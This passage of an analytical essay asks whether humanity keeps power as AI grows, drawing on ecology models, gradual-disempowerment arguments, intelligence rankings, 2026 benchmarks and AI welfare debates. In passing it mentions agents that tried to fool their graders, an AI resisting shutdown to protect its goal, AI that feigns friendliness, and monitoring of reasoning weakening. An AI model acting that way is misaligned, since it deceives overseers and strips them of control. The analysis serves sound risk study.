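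- People can own property. If robots do the work, the owners of the robots still receive an income, and a society can share that income out. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, which came to $1,884 each in 2014.
- People can vote. Alaskans created their fund by amending the state constitution, with a majority of two to one.
- People can revolt, while horses accepted their replacement without protest.
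- People want the company of other people, so they will go on paying for human teachers, actors and bartenders.

Ownership would help few people unless it became much more equal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a society has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of the society's wealth. Most people would therefore have to vote or revolt to get a share.

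Another reply is that AI may not be a close substitute for human workers. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same margin at everything horses did. AI, by contrast, might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, so people could specialise where its advantage was smallest. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology themselves. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that Leontief's conclusion follows easily if AI is a perfect substitute, but says it depends entirely on that assumption.

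Tabarrok is right that people are more adaptable than horses, but he accepts that an imperfect substitute can still push wages below what a worker needs to live on. He would also worry if AI stopped getting much more intelligent while robots became good enough to take many human jobs without making society much richer.

All these replies depend on people still running the state. Property protects its owner only if courts and police enforce the owner's rights, and an election matters only if officials and soldiers accept the result. People do those jobs today. If machines did them, the advantages that people have over horses might be worth much less.

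### A predator that finds other food

Need can restrain a powerful party without laws or good intentions. A simple model from ecology shows how this works, and what can happen when the need disappears. Imagine an island with N birds and P cats:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP

dP/dt = P(eaN + s − m − qP)

The first equation gives how fast the number of birds changes. A small bird population grows at rate r, and its growth slows as it approaches K, the largest number the island can support. The cats eat aNP birds a year. The second equation does the same for the cats. Each cat adds eaN to the cat population by eating birds and s by eating other food. Deaths subtract m per cat, and crowding subtracts qP per cat.

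Let r = 0.5, K = 1,000, a = 0.01, e = 0.1, m = 0.1 and q = 0.005. These values are illustrative and do not come from a real island. If birds are the only food, s = 0. The bird population is then steady when 0.5(1 − N/1,000) = 0.01P, and the cat population is steady when 0.001N − 0.1 = 0.005P. Both conditions are met with 280 birds and 36 cats.

The birds in this model survive because cats that eat too many of them go hungry, not because any cat spares them. If the number of birds falls below 100, the cats die faster than they breed, even when there are few cats, and the birds can recover.

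Now suppose someone releases rabbits, which feed the cats well enough to make s = 0.4. The island could then support (0.4 − 0.1)/0.005 = 60 cats with no birds. Sixty cats kill birds at a rate of 60 per cent a year, but the birds can increase at no more than 50 per cent a year, so they die out. Each cat hunts exactly as before, but the number of cats no longer falls when birds become scarce.

Smaller amounts of other food have smaller effects:

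| Growth from other food (s) | Birds | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 60 |

Once s is above 0.1, the cats could survive without birds, but the birds do not die out until s reaches 0.35. So a species can survive even after its predator is able to live without it. Its fate also depends on how numerous the predator becomes.

In 1977 the ecologist Robert Holt showed that two prey species can harm each other through a shared predator, even if they never compete for food or space. When one becomes more common, it supports more predators, which then eat more of the other. Holt called this apparent competition, because an observer who didn't notice the predator might think the two prey were competing directly.

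Something like this probably happened on Macquarie Island, halfway between Australia and Antarctica. Sealers brought cats to the island early in the nineteenth century, and its parakeets survived alongside them for decades. Sealers then released rabbits in the late 1870s, and the parakeets were gone by about 1891. Most of the island's seabirds leave for the winter. Before the rabbits arrived, cats would have gone hungry in those months, but now they could eat rabbits until the seabirds returned. Sealers had also introduced the weka, a predatory bird from New Zealand, which probably ate rabbits and parakeets too. In 2000 Franck Courchamp and colleagues modelled the same process for cats, rabbits and seabirds, and found that rabbits could drive the birds extinct.

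If powerful AI took land and energy that people needed, people would be in the position of the birds, and robots that could replace human labour would be the rabbits. AI systems that relied on human workers would run into trouble if they left those workers without food or power, but systems with robots could keep growing.

However, the model leaves out several things that could save people. Unlike cats, an AI could foresee a shortage and keep people in reserve in case its robots failed. People can also see the substitute coming and limit it, and they can bargain, whereas birds have nothing to offer a cat. The model gives the cats no values, so they never spare a bird because they like it. It also assumes that cats with plenty of rabbits hunt birds as much as ever, although some predators switch to whatever is easiest to catch, and farmers with tractors didn't work their horses harder. The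 model therefore shows only that losing a restraint can be fatal, even if nobody becomes more hostile.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about human society in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hold that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep people alive and fairly cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

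Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of national output. Businesses make what people want largely because people earn money by working. If AI did the work, most people would lose that income unless someone redistributed it. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but decide less and less about what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

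Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. For example, states that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect everywhere. Jordan Fisher adds in *Liberty by Design* that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. This limits what a commander can do, and an automated army would remove that limit.

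The argument about culture is the closest to the model of cats and rabbits. Kulveit and colleagues compare some harmful ideas to parasites. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them, and this has limited the damage ideologies can do. If AI systems could also preserve and spread ideas, an ideology could survive the ruin of its human believers, just as the cats survived the loss of the birds.

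People as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. A company might replace its staff because its rivals have done so, and a government might automate its army because its enemies have.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state keep the economy in check, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens would depend on the state for everything, but the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. By Emerson's equation, this would increase the state's power over its citizens and reduce their power over it.

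Dependence explains only part of why states treat people well, though. Medieval kings needed peasants for nearly all their food and income but gave them hardly any say in government. Modern democracies spend heavily on retired people, whose labour they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have votes and working relatives, so they benefit from a system that still relies on workers. That may be true, but nobody can be sure how much support for pensioners would survive if the state needed no workers.

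### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks this kind of scenario leaves out how people would react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for treating technology as the main force in history. Both papers describe feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies using their profits to lobby for weaker rules. Jedlička argues that they leave out feedback in the other direction, such as job losses that lead to protests and then to stricter rules, and that the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

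Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of losing control to AI could lead to strikes, new laws or political movements well before AI could take control.

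This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or inevitable. But Jedlička overstates how far Kulveit and colleagues ignore opposition. They discuss boycotts, strikes, regulation and protest, and argue that AI would weaken each of them. A strike does little harm to a company that can replace the strikers with AI, and a government with enough AI surveillance might stop a protest before it began. Roland's examples come from the history of weapons, nearly all of which needed people to use them. Resistance is therefore most likely to work if it comes early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

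Jedlička suggests that expecting very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity. He also suggests that the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions as well as from the technology.

People might also use AI to defend their influence. If everyone had an AI that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them when they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues do not think faithful AI would be enough, because the pressure to replace people comes from competition. Each shareholder's AI might correctly advise that replacing workers would raise profits. The shareholders could all be better off with a law that preserved some human control, but they would first have to agree on one, and so would rival countries. Good AI advisers would make such agreements easier to reach, so this reply deserves more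 weight than Kulveit and colleagues give it.

### An AI with no wish to dominate

The comparison with gorillas may also be misleading because natural selection produced both humans and gorillas. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that natural selection tends to make animals selfish and aggressive, but intelligence alone does not. Two equally intelligent beings could have completely different goals, or none. AI developers are more like dog breeders, who for thousands of years have kept aggressive dogs from having puppies. Companies likewise try to correct chatbots that insult or harm their customers, and people still decide which systems to release.

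This is a strong objection to the view that a very intelligent machine must want power. It does not show that people would be safe, because a machine can do great harm without wanting power for its own sake. Russell expects the danger to come from goals that people give machines but specify badly. For example, an AI whose only goal was to maximize its factory's output of chips would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since that would stop production. It would also have a reason to take electricity from nearby towns if it could.

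The comparison with dogs has limits too. Dogs still bite, and thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle or sheep, as Human Progress acknowledges. Developers select AI systems for performance as well as friendliness, and may not notice a fault that appears only when a system has more power. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool the system grading them had been selected this way too.

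*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, argues that even a harmless AI could end up working for people who want to dominate, and that competition could be dangerous even if nobody wanted to dominate. It gives the example of two countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country spends everything it can on making its people happy, while the other spends less on them and more on technology. The second becomes stronger and may take over the first. Until now, countries that spent money on their people's health and education often grew stronger as a result, because those people worked. They would lose that advantage if AI did the work.

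Good values could still protect people without any dependence. Parents look after babies who do nothing useful for them. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, still plough with horses because their communities restrict tractors. A reader's comment on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* calls the Amish "an aligned superintelligence" from a horse's point of view, meaning a far more intelligent being whose goals suit the horse. However, Amish horses work hard and have no choice about it.

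Gorillas have benefited from human values as well. The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016, after conservationists began paying for patrols and veterinary care. Tourism has helped too, and Rwanda charges most foreign visitors $1,500 to spend an hour with a gorilla family. But people could live well without mountain gorillas, and many who donate to protect them will never see one.

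Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people would not have to rely on being useful to an AI that cared about them. They think developers are very unlikely to produce such an AI with current methods, while Human Progress expects selecting friendly systems to work well. If developers fail, an AI's need for people could still protect them for a time, but people could rely on that protection less as the AI became more capable.

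## The view that other intelligences are different, not inferior

Agüera y Arcas thinks it makes little sense to ask whether people or AI will rank higher, because pecking orders belong within a species. A related view is that nobody can rank minds of different kinds. People who hold it often say that an animal's or a machine's intelligence is different from ours, not inferior. This matters for dependence because two parties are more likely to need each other if each does something well that the other does badly.

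The phrase "different, not inferior" combines the claim that no single scale ranks all minds with the claim that a mind that did rank lower would not matter less for that reason. Either could be true without the other. An adult beats a newborn on any test of reasoning, so the two are easy to rank, but hardly anyone thinks the baby's pain matters less. A chess program and a weather model are good at such different things that ranking them would be pointless, yet few people think either one matters morally.

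### The Great Chain of Being

The idea of a single scale goes back at least to Aristotle, who put animals above plants because animals can move and sense. He also ranked animals with blood above those without, and animals that bear live young above those that lay eggs.

Medieval Christian and Islamic thinkers extended this into the Great Chain of Being, or *scala naturae* ("ladder of nature"), which ran from God through angels, people, animals and plants down to minerals. Each rank had the powers of the ranks below it and something more. Plants grow, animals also move and feel, and people also reason. *Trees and networks before and after Darwin* mentions a very detailed version by Charles de Bouelles with 25 levels, four of them for earth, water, air and fire.

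The chain ranked worth as well as ability, since a higher place meant being closer to God. Rulers liked this because, if God had arranged all creation in ranks, a subject who rebelled against a king was rebelling against nature.

Darwin replaced the ladder of species with a branching tree. Humans and chimpanzees have been evolving for the same length of time since their lineages split, so chimpanzees are not an earlier stage of humans. In a notebook he began in 1837, Darwin wrote that it is "absurd to talk of one animal being higher than another". He noted that people rank the cleverest animals highest, but a bee would no doubt rank them by instinct.

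Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, point out that psychologists who compare species still write about "higher" and "advanced" cognition, although biologists do not write about higher locomotion or sophisticated metabolism. Researchers have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but they do not judge people by their likeness to crows. Barton and Barrett argue that thinking cannot be separated from the body that does it, so a scale of intelligence that ignores wings, hands and sonar leaves out much of what evolved.

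### Testing animals on their own tasks

Improbable Research's *Ig Nobel winner Frans de Waal* (2013) quotes an essay in which the primatologist wrote that whether a person or an ape is smarter "depends on the task". He wanted researchers to test each species on skills it uses in its own life. According to Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart*, he thought it unfair to ask whether a squirrel can count to ten, because counting is not central to a squirrel's life.

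The wrong test can also hide an ability. Researchers once gave gibbons a stick and left a banana just out of reach. Chimpanzees given the same task soon pulled the banana in, but the gibbons failed, and researchers concluded that they were backward. The primatologist Benjamin Beck then noticed that a gibbon's hooked hands suit swinging from branches but are bad at picking things up off the ground. He tested gibbons on pulling strings to get food, and when he raised the strings to shoulder height, they did about as well as other apes.

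De Waal's most famous example was Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published the experiment in 2007:

1. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen.
2. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares covered them.
3. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath, from lowest to highest.

With the longest viewing time, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80 per cent of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students' accuracy fell to about 40 per cent, while Ayumu's stayed near 80.

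However, Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people a lot of practice, and both reached Ayumu's level. De Waal accepts this result in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, an extract from his 2016 book, but adds that Ayumu can remember nine numerals with 80 per cent accuracy, which no person had managed. In the nine-numeral task as de Waal describes it, though, the squares appear only when the player starts tapping, so Ayumu can study the screen first.

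Matsuzawa was dismayed that scientists had trained to beat a chimpanzee at a memory task, and said he did not understand "this need for us to always be superior in all domains". Wounded pride may have been part of their motive, but the training was also a fair control, because anyone comparing the memories of two species has to give both time to learn the task.

The Kyoto chimpanzees had plenty of time to practice. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes teaching six of them to put the numerals from 1 to 19 in order. Ayumu and his mother came to the test booth on 630 days in less than four years. Another chimpanzee, Pal, learned to order two-digit numerals without a mistake. Six people also took the test, but only in a version that kept the numerals visible, so the study could not settle the argument about memory.

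Ayumu's performance is therefore good evidence that a chimpanzee can match people at a task where people would have expected to do better, and weaker evidence that chimpanzees are better at it. Rik Smits, in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, accuses de Waal of replacing one dogma with another. That seems too harsh, since de Waal agreed that humans are special in some ways. He objected to assuming, without testing, that they are superior in every mental ability.

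### Stephenson's three axes

The novelist Neal Stephenson, in *Remarks on AI from NZ*, a talk he published in 2025, suggests thinking about AI as people think about animals. People have always lived among other intelligences, he says, including bats that find their way by sound and sheepdogs that herd sheep better than any person. He proposes placing each kind of animal on three axes: how much people matter to it, how well it understands human minds, and how dangerous it is to people. AI systems could go on the same axes:

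| Animal | How it relates to people | AI that Stephenson compares to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapdog | Cannot live without them and reads their moods | Chatbots that exist to please their users |
| Sheepdog | Does useful work that they cannot do themselves | AI with skills that people lack |
| Raven | Recognises them but does not care about them | AI that is aware of people and indifferent to them |
| Dragonfly | Probably does not know they exist | AI that does not know people exist |
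| Horse | Can kill them by accident | AI that harms people inadvertently |
| Bear | Can kill them on purpose | AI that harms people deliberately |

The proposal is more useful because none of its axes measures intelligence. A parent deciding whether to let a child near a horse needs to know how strong the horse is and how easily it panics, but hardly needs to know how it would do on a memory test.

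But AI could combine these traits as no animal does. Dogs understand people well and usually like them, while bears understand little about people. An AI system could understand people better than any dog and care about them no more than a bear does. One system can also behave like several of the animals. It might flatter a user in a chat and then, working as an agent, try to break into a computer.

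Stephenson finds some hope in competition in nature, which "prevents any one species from establishing complete dominance". Even *Tyrannosaurus rex* faced threats from *Triceratops* and parasites. He would like someone to build AI systems whose only purpose is to prey on other AI systems, by feeding them false data or cutting off their power. But people are an exception, since competition has not stopped them from taking over much of the planet. Rival AI systems might keep each other in check, but they could also fight over land and energy that people need.

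He also suggests that people might end up like eyelash mites, which live on dead skin at the base of human eyelashes, where most people never notice them. People might likewise thrive on what powerful AI discarded. The mites depend completely on people, who don't need them, and they are safe because they are too small and harmless to be worth removing. People would be much harder to overlook because they use far more land and energy.

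### The case for one scale

Darwin also wrote the best-known statement of the opposing view, that the difference in mind between people and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind" (*The Descent of Man*, 1871). De Waal relied on the same continuity when he argued that apes think and remember much as people do. But minds are easier to compare when they are more alike.

Some studies have found that species that are strong in one ability do tend to be strong in others. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) counted reports of tool use, innovation, social learning and similar behaviour in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, even after adjusting for how much researchers had studied each species. This suggests that primates differ in something like general intelligence, but it is much less useful for comparing a monkey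 with a crow.

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that would cover any mind at all, including a machine. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is any situation that responds to what the agent does and gives it a score. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score in that environment, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simple environments have a low K. Each score is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is a single number, the sum of the weighted scores over every environment that a computer could simulate.

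An advantage of the measure is that it isn't built around human skills. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for everything. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that an agent that is ideal under one language can score close to the minimum under another. The choice of language therefore partly determines which abilities count most.

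More practical evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to AI systems. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and a single underlying factor explained much of the variation. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models and found three factors, but these were also related to each other.

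These results compare AI systems only with each other, so they don't place AI and people on one scale. Language models probably get better at many things together because developers give newer ones more data and computing power, just as reading and running improve together among children of mixed ages because both improve with age. Still, the results suggest that AI's weaknesses will shrink as its strengths grow, which makes it less likely that people will remain better at many tasks.

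### When one mind outranks another

A small example shows how two minds can be impossible to rank now and easy to rank later. Suppose a person and two versions of an AI system get these scores out of 100. The numbers are made up:

| Task | Person | Earlier AI | Later AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 40 | 90 | 95 |
| Writing software | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Judging research ideas | 80 | 60 | 85 |
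| Repairing a pump | 70 | 30 | 75 |

The earlier AI leads on two tasks and the person on the other two. If all four count equally, the AI averages 65 and the person 60. If repairing a pump counts double, the person averages 62 and the AI 58. The scores don't determine which weighting is right, so on these figures neither is smarter overall.

The later AI does better on every task, so it comes out ahead under any set of weights, as long as none is negative. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's measure, because an agent that does better in every environment gets a higher total whichever programming language the measure uses. "Different, not inferior" therefore correctly describes the person and the earlier AI compared with each other, but not when either is compared with the later AI.

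A defender could always add another task, such as comforting a grieving friend, and make the person unrankable again. But this defence is almost too easy, because on the strictest view people do not outrank a pocket calculator either, since it multiplies faster than any person. Questions of power depend on who is better at the tasks that decide who controls whom. Ayumu may remember numerals better than most people, but people built the booth, chose the task and control the raisins he gets as rewards.

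Even if two kinds of intelligence can't be ranked, neither has to depend on the other. People hardly need calculators for most purposes, and calculators have no needs. An AI system that lacked just one human skill would depend on people only if it needed that skill and could not get it elsewhere.

### Where AI led and lagged in 2026

AI abilities in 2026 look like the middle column of the example. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, describes the proof as one of the developments that spooked many people in the industry. In October OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts, all by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*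 (2026). A system able to make progress on open problems had also made a mistake that would lose marks in a school exam, as human mathematicians sometimes do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is subtitled *The jagged frontier*, a common name for this unevenness in AI ability. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over, so the models may not account for the whole gain.

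AI agents perform very differently from job to job, which the averages don't show. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). These are related jobs in the same company, and a person who was good at one would probably not be hopeless at the other.

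AI also lagged behind experienced researchers at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using AI safety research proposals written by an AI model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which confident researchers had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the higher-scored proposal 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

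Even 60 per cent may overstate the model's ability, because someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would get between about 40 and 60 per cent right 95 times out of 100. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers from 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated them furthest behind the human papers on expected success. They gave the worst ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, so these were probably not brilliant directions that people had missed. *rTaste* (2026) asked AI agents to read a new paper and propose five cheap experiments.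 The agents were better at proposing experiments than at choosing between them and predicting their results.

TASTE counts a model as right when it agrees with human researchers, so a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. De Waal would have recognised this limitation. *IdeaTaste* partly avoids it through expert reviews, but those experts were also human. A fairer test would be to carry out the proposals and see which worked. That takes much longer, and some safety research is about risks that nobody can observe yet.

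### A lasting difference or a shrinking list

The human lead in judgement could last, or judgement could be the next ability that turns out not to be unique to humans. According to de Waal, people usually repeat a claim that some ability is uniquely human until new findings challenge it, and the claim then lingers for a while before everyone abandons it. He was writing about animals, but people have often had to abandon claims about what computers could never do, as they did with chess.

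AI researchers do not sound confident that people will keep their lead over AI. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers complained about their agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. Baig and colleagues also think that future models could close the gap in TASTE. Fable 5 already agreed with researchers 69 per cent of the time when the two proposals answered different questions.

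Others think that choosing goals is a different kind of problem. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a podcast debate, 张 reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all mental work on computers within three or four years, but thinks that deciding what people actually want will be the last area where humans keep an advantage. Another guest, Charlie O'Neill, cited Alec Radford, who chose to train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text when other researchers hoped to solve intelligence through games. O'Neill regards that choice as an intuitive leap that nobody could have made by optimising a known goal, and doubts that anyone knows whether AI can make such leaps.

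O'Neill's example concerns a skill, which AI could acquire. Schulman's point is more durable, because deciding what people want is partly a matter of authority. An accountant may know better than a client how the client should invest, but the client still has the right to decide. People could keep that right even if AI surpassed them at every task, but they would keep it because of laws and agreements, not because AI needed them to decide.

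The evidence on the whole suggests that the list of things humans do better than AI is shrinking. AI progressed fastest on work whose answers can be checked, such as proofs and code, and much more slowly on judging ideas, so humans could keep their lead in judgement for years longer. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so people may not know exactly when they lose the lead.

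### What gives a mind moral standing

If AI ever surpassed people at everything, the claim that less intelligent beings are not worth less would become more important to people, because they would then be the less intelligent ones. Anyone who thinks people matter more than pigs because people are cleverer has to explain why a superintelligence would not matter more than people.

Philosophers say that a being has moral standing if its interests count in their own right. A car has no standing, so scratching one is wrong only because it upsets the owner. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that people should decide how to treat an animal by asking whether it can suffer. He rejected reason and speech as tests because a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby.

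The Australian philosopher Peter Singer developed this into a principle of equal consideration of interests in *Animal Liberation* (1975). It requires people to give the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. Singer compares slapping a horse with slapping a baby. A slap that the horse barely feels could hurt the baby badly, so slapping the baby is worse. But some harder blow would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and hitting the horse that hard without a good reason would be just as wrong.

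Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. A pig has no interest in voting, so denying it a vote does it no harm. Intelligence can affect what interests a being has. Singer thinks that someone with plans for the future usually loses more by dying than an animal that lives from moment to moment. He therefore accepts that mental abilities can matter, but holds that the same pain counts equally whether the being that feels it is more or less intelligent.

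For Bentham and Singer, moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Many other philosophers also accept sentience as sufficient. Immanuel Kant instead based moral standing on rational agency, and thought that people had no direct duties to animals. An AI system that reasoned well but felt nothing might therefore have standing on a Kantian view, but would have none on Singer's.

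### The dispute over AI welfare

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. A robustly agentic system can pursue goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions. The paper does not claim that any existing system has moral standing. It recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

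Their argument is about risk, like the case for wearing a seat belt even when you don't expect to crash. Sebo and Long suggested in an earlier paper that even a one in a thousand chance that a being is sentient is enough to give its interests some weight. If a company ran a million copies of a system with that chance, the expected number of sentient beings would be 1,000. Critics can fairly answer that one in a thousand is a guess, and that multiplying it by a million does not make it more reliable.

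The evidence of feeling is much weaker for AI than for animals. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, so they could talk convincingly about suffering whether or not they felt anything. A chimpanzee that screams when it is burned did not learn to do so from descriptions of pain. Researchers therefore look at how an AI system works as well as at what it writes. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Long and colleagues listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a central workspace that shares information between specialised parts. They concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features.

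Some developers have begun to act. Anthropic started a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025. That August it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and in November it promised to preserve the weights of its released models and to interview models before retiring them. These steps cost little and would do little harm if the models felt nothing. They do not resolve harder questions, such as whether a company may delete a sentient system or make it work without pay.

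Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, called this kind of work "premature, and frankly dangerous" in an August 2025 essay. He expects that companies will be able to build what he calls seemingly conscious AI within a few years, using existing methods. Such a system would remember its users, talk about its experiences and claim to have feelings. Suleyman fears that many people would believe it, become attached to it and campaign for its rights, which would distract society from people and animals. He wants companies to avoid making AI appear conscious.

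The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made a related argument in a 2010 essay with the deliberately provocative title *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She meant that robots should be servants that people own, not that people should mistreat anyone. People design robots and choose their goals, so she thinks they don't need to build robots to which they would owe anything. Treating a robot as a person also lets its makers and owners shift responsibility onto it. If a delivery robot injures a child, the company should not be able to blame the robot.

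Suleyman is right that mistaken sympathy could do harm, and Bryson is right about responsibility, but neither argument shows that AI cannot be sentient. Bryson's advice comes too late for a system that somebody has already built, perhaps without realising what it was. The two sides also agree more than their dispute suggests. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who think that AI could deserve rights, recommended in 2015 that developers avoid making systems whose moral standing is unclear. Suleyman could accept that policy, although companies that profit from lifelike chatbots may not.

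### Respect and caution

A mind can be different from ours and still be dangerous. Wasps and viruses are very unlike people, and both can kill them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats the strangeness of AI as a reason for alarm. His September 2026 essay, *An Alien Mind*, describes modern AI as "grown more than designed". The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026) quotes his warning that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also concedes that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

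Moral standing does not make a mind safe either, because people can have duties towards a being that has no concern for them. Carlsmith illustrates this with two documentaries. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster dives in a kelp forest every day until a wary octopus reaches out and touches his hand. Carlsmith admires Foster's gentleness and would like people to meet AI with some of the same respect and curiosity. He prefers the term "fellow creature" to words such as "tool" and "competitor", which he thinks leave these out.

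*Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska. He loved them and refused to put electric fences around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site thought Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes.

Treadwell was probably right that bears have feelings and deserve respect, but he was wrong to expect them to respect him in return. A bear killed him, but this doesn't prove that bears are mindless, since human murderers have minds too. Carlsmith concludes that people need to see another being as both a fellow creature and a possible danger.

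Developers train AI systems to seem human, and a system might also have reasons to seem more sentient or friendlier than it is. Bears, by contrast, made no effort to mislead Treadwell. An AI that understood people better than they understood themselves could win their trust whether or not it deserved it, so a feeling of kinship is weaker evidence of safety with AI than with an animal.

Respect and caution can conflict. Long, Sebo and Toni Sims pointed out in 2025 that common safety measures, such as confining AI systems, deceiving them in tests and shutting them down, would raise ethical questions if the systems had moral standing. That is a reason to look for less harmful measures but not to give up on safety, just as a vet who cares about a bear still sedates it before examining its teeth.

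## Could AI systems do without people?

The second reading holds only if AI depends on people, which it does at present. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would run short of fuel, nobody would repair faults, and the world's AI systems would soon stop. The reading fails if a later generation of AI could keep running without people.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, proposed a definition of the point at which AI systems could do without people. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Butler had set much the same condition when he linked machines' dependence on people to their inability to reproduce. Cotra chose this milestone partly because AI systems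 that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too.

### What people supply today

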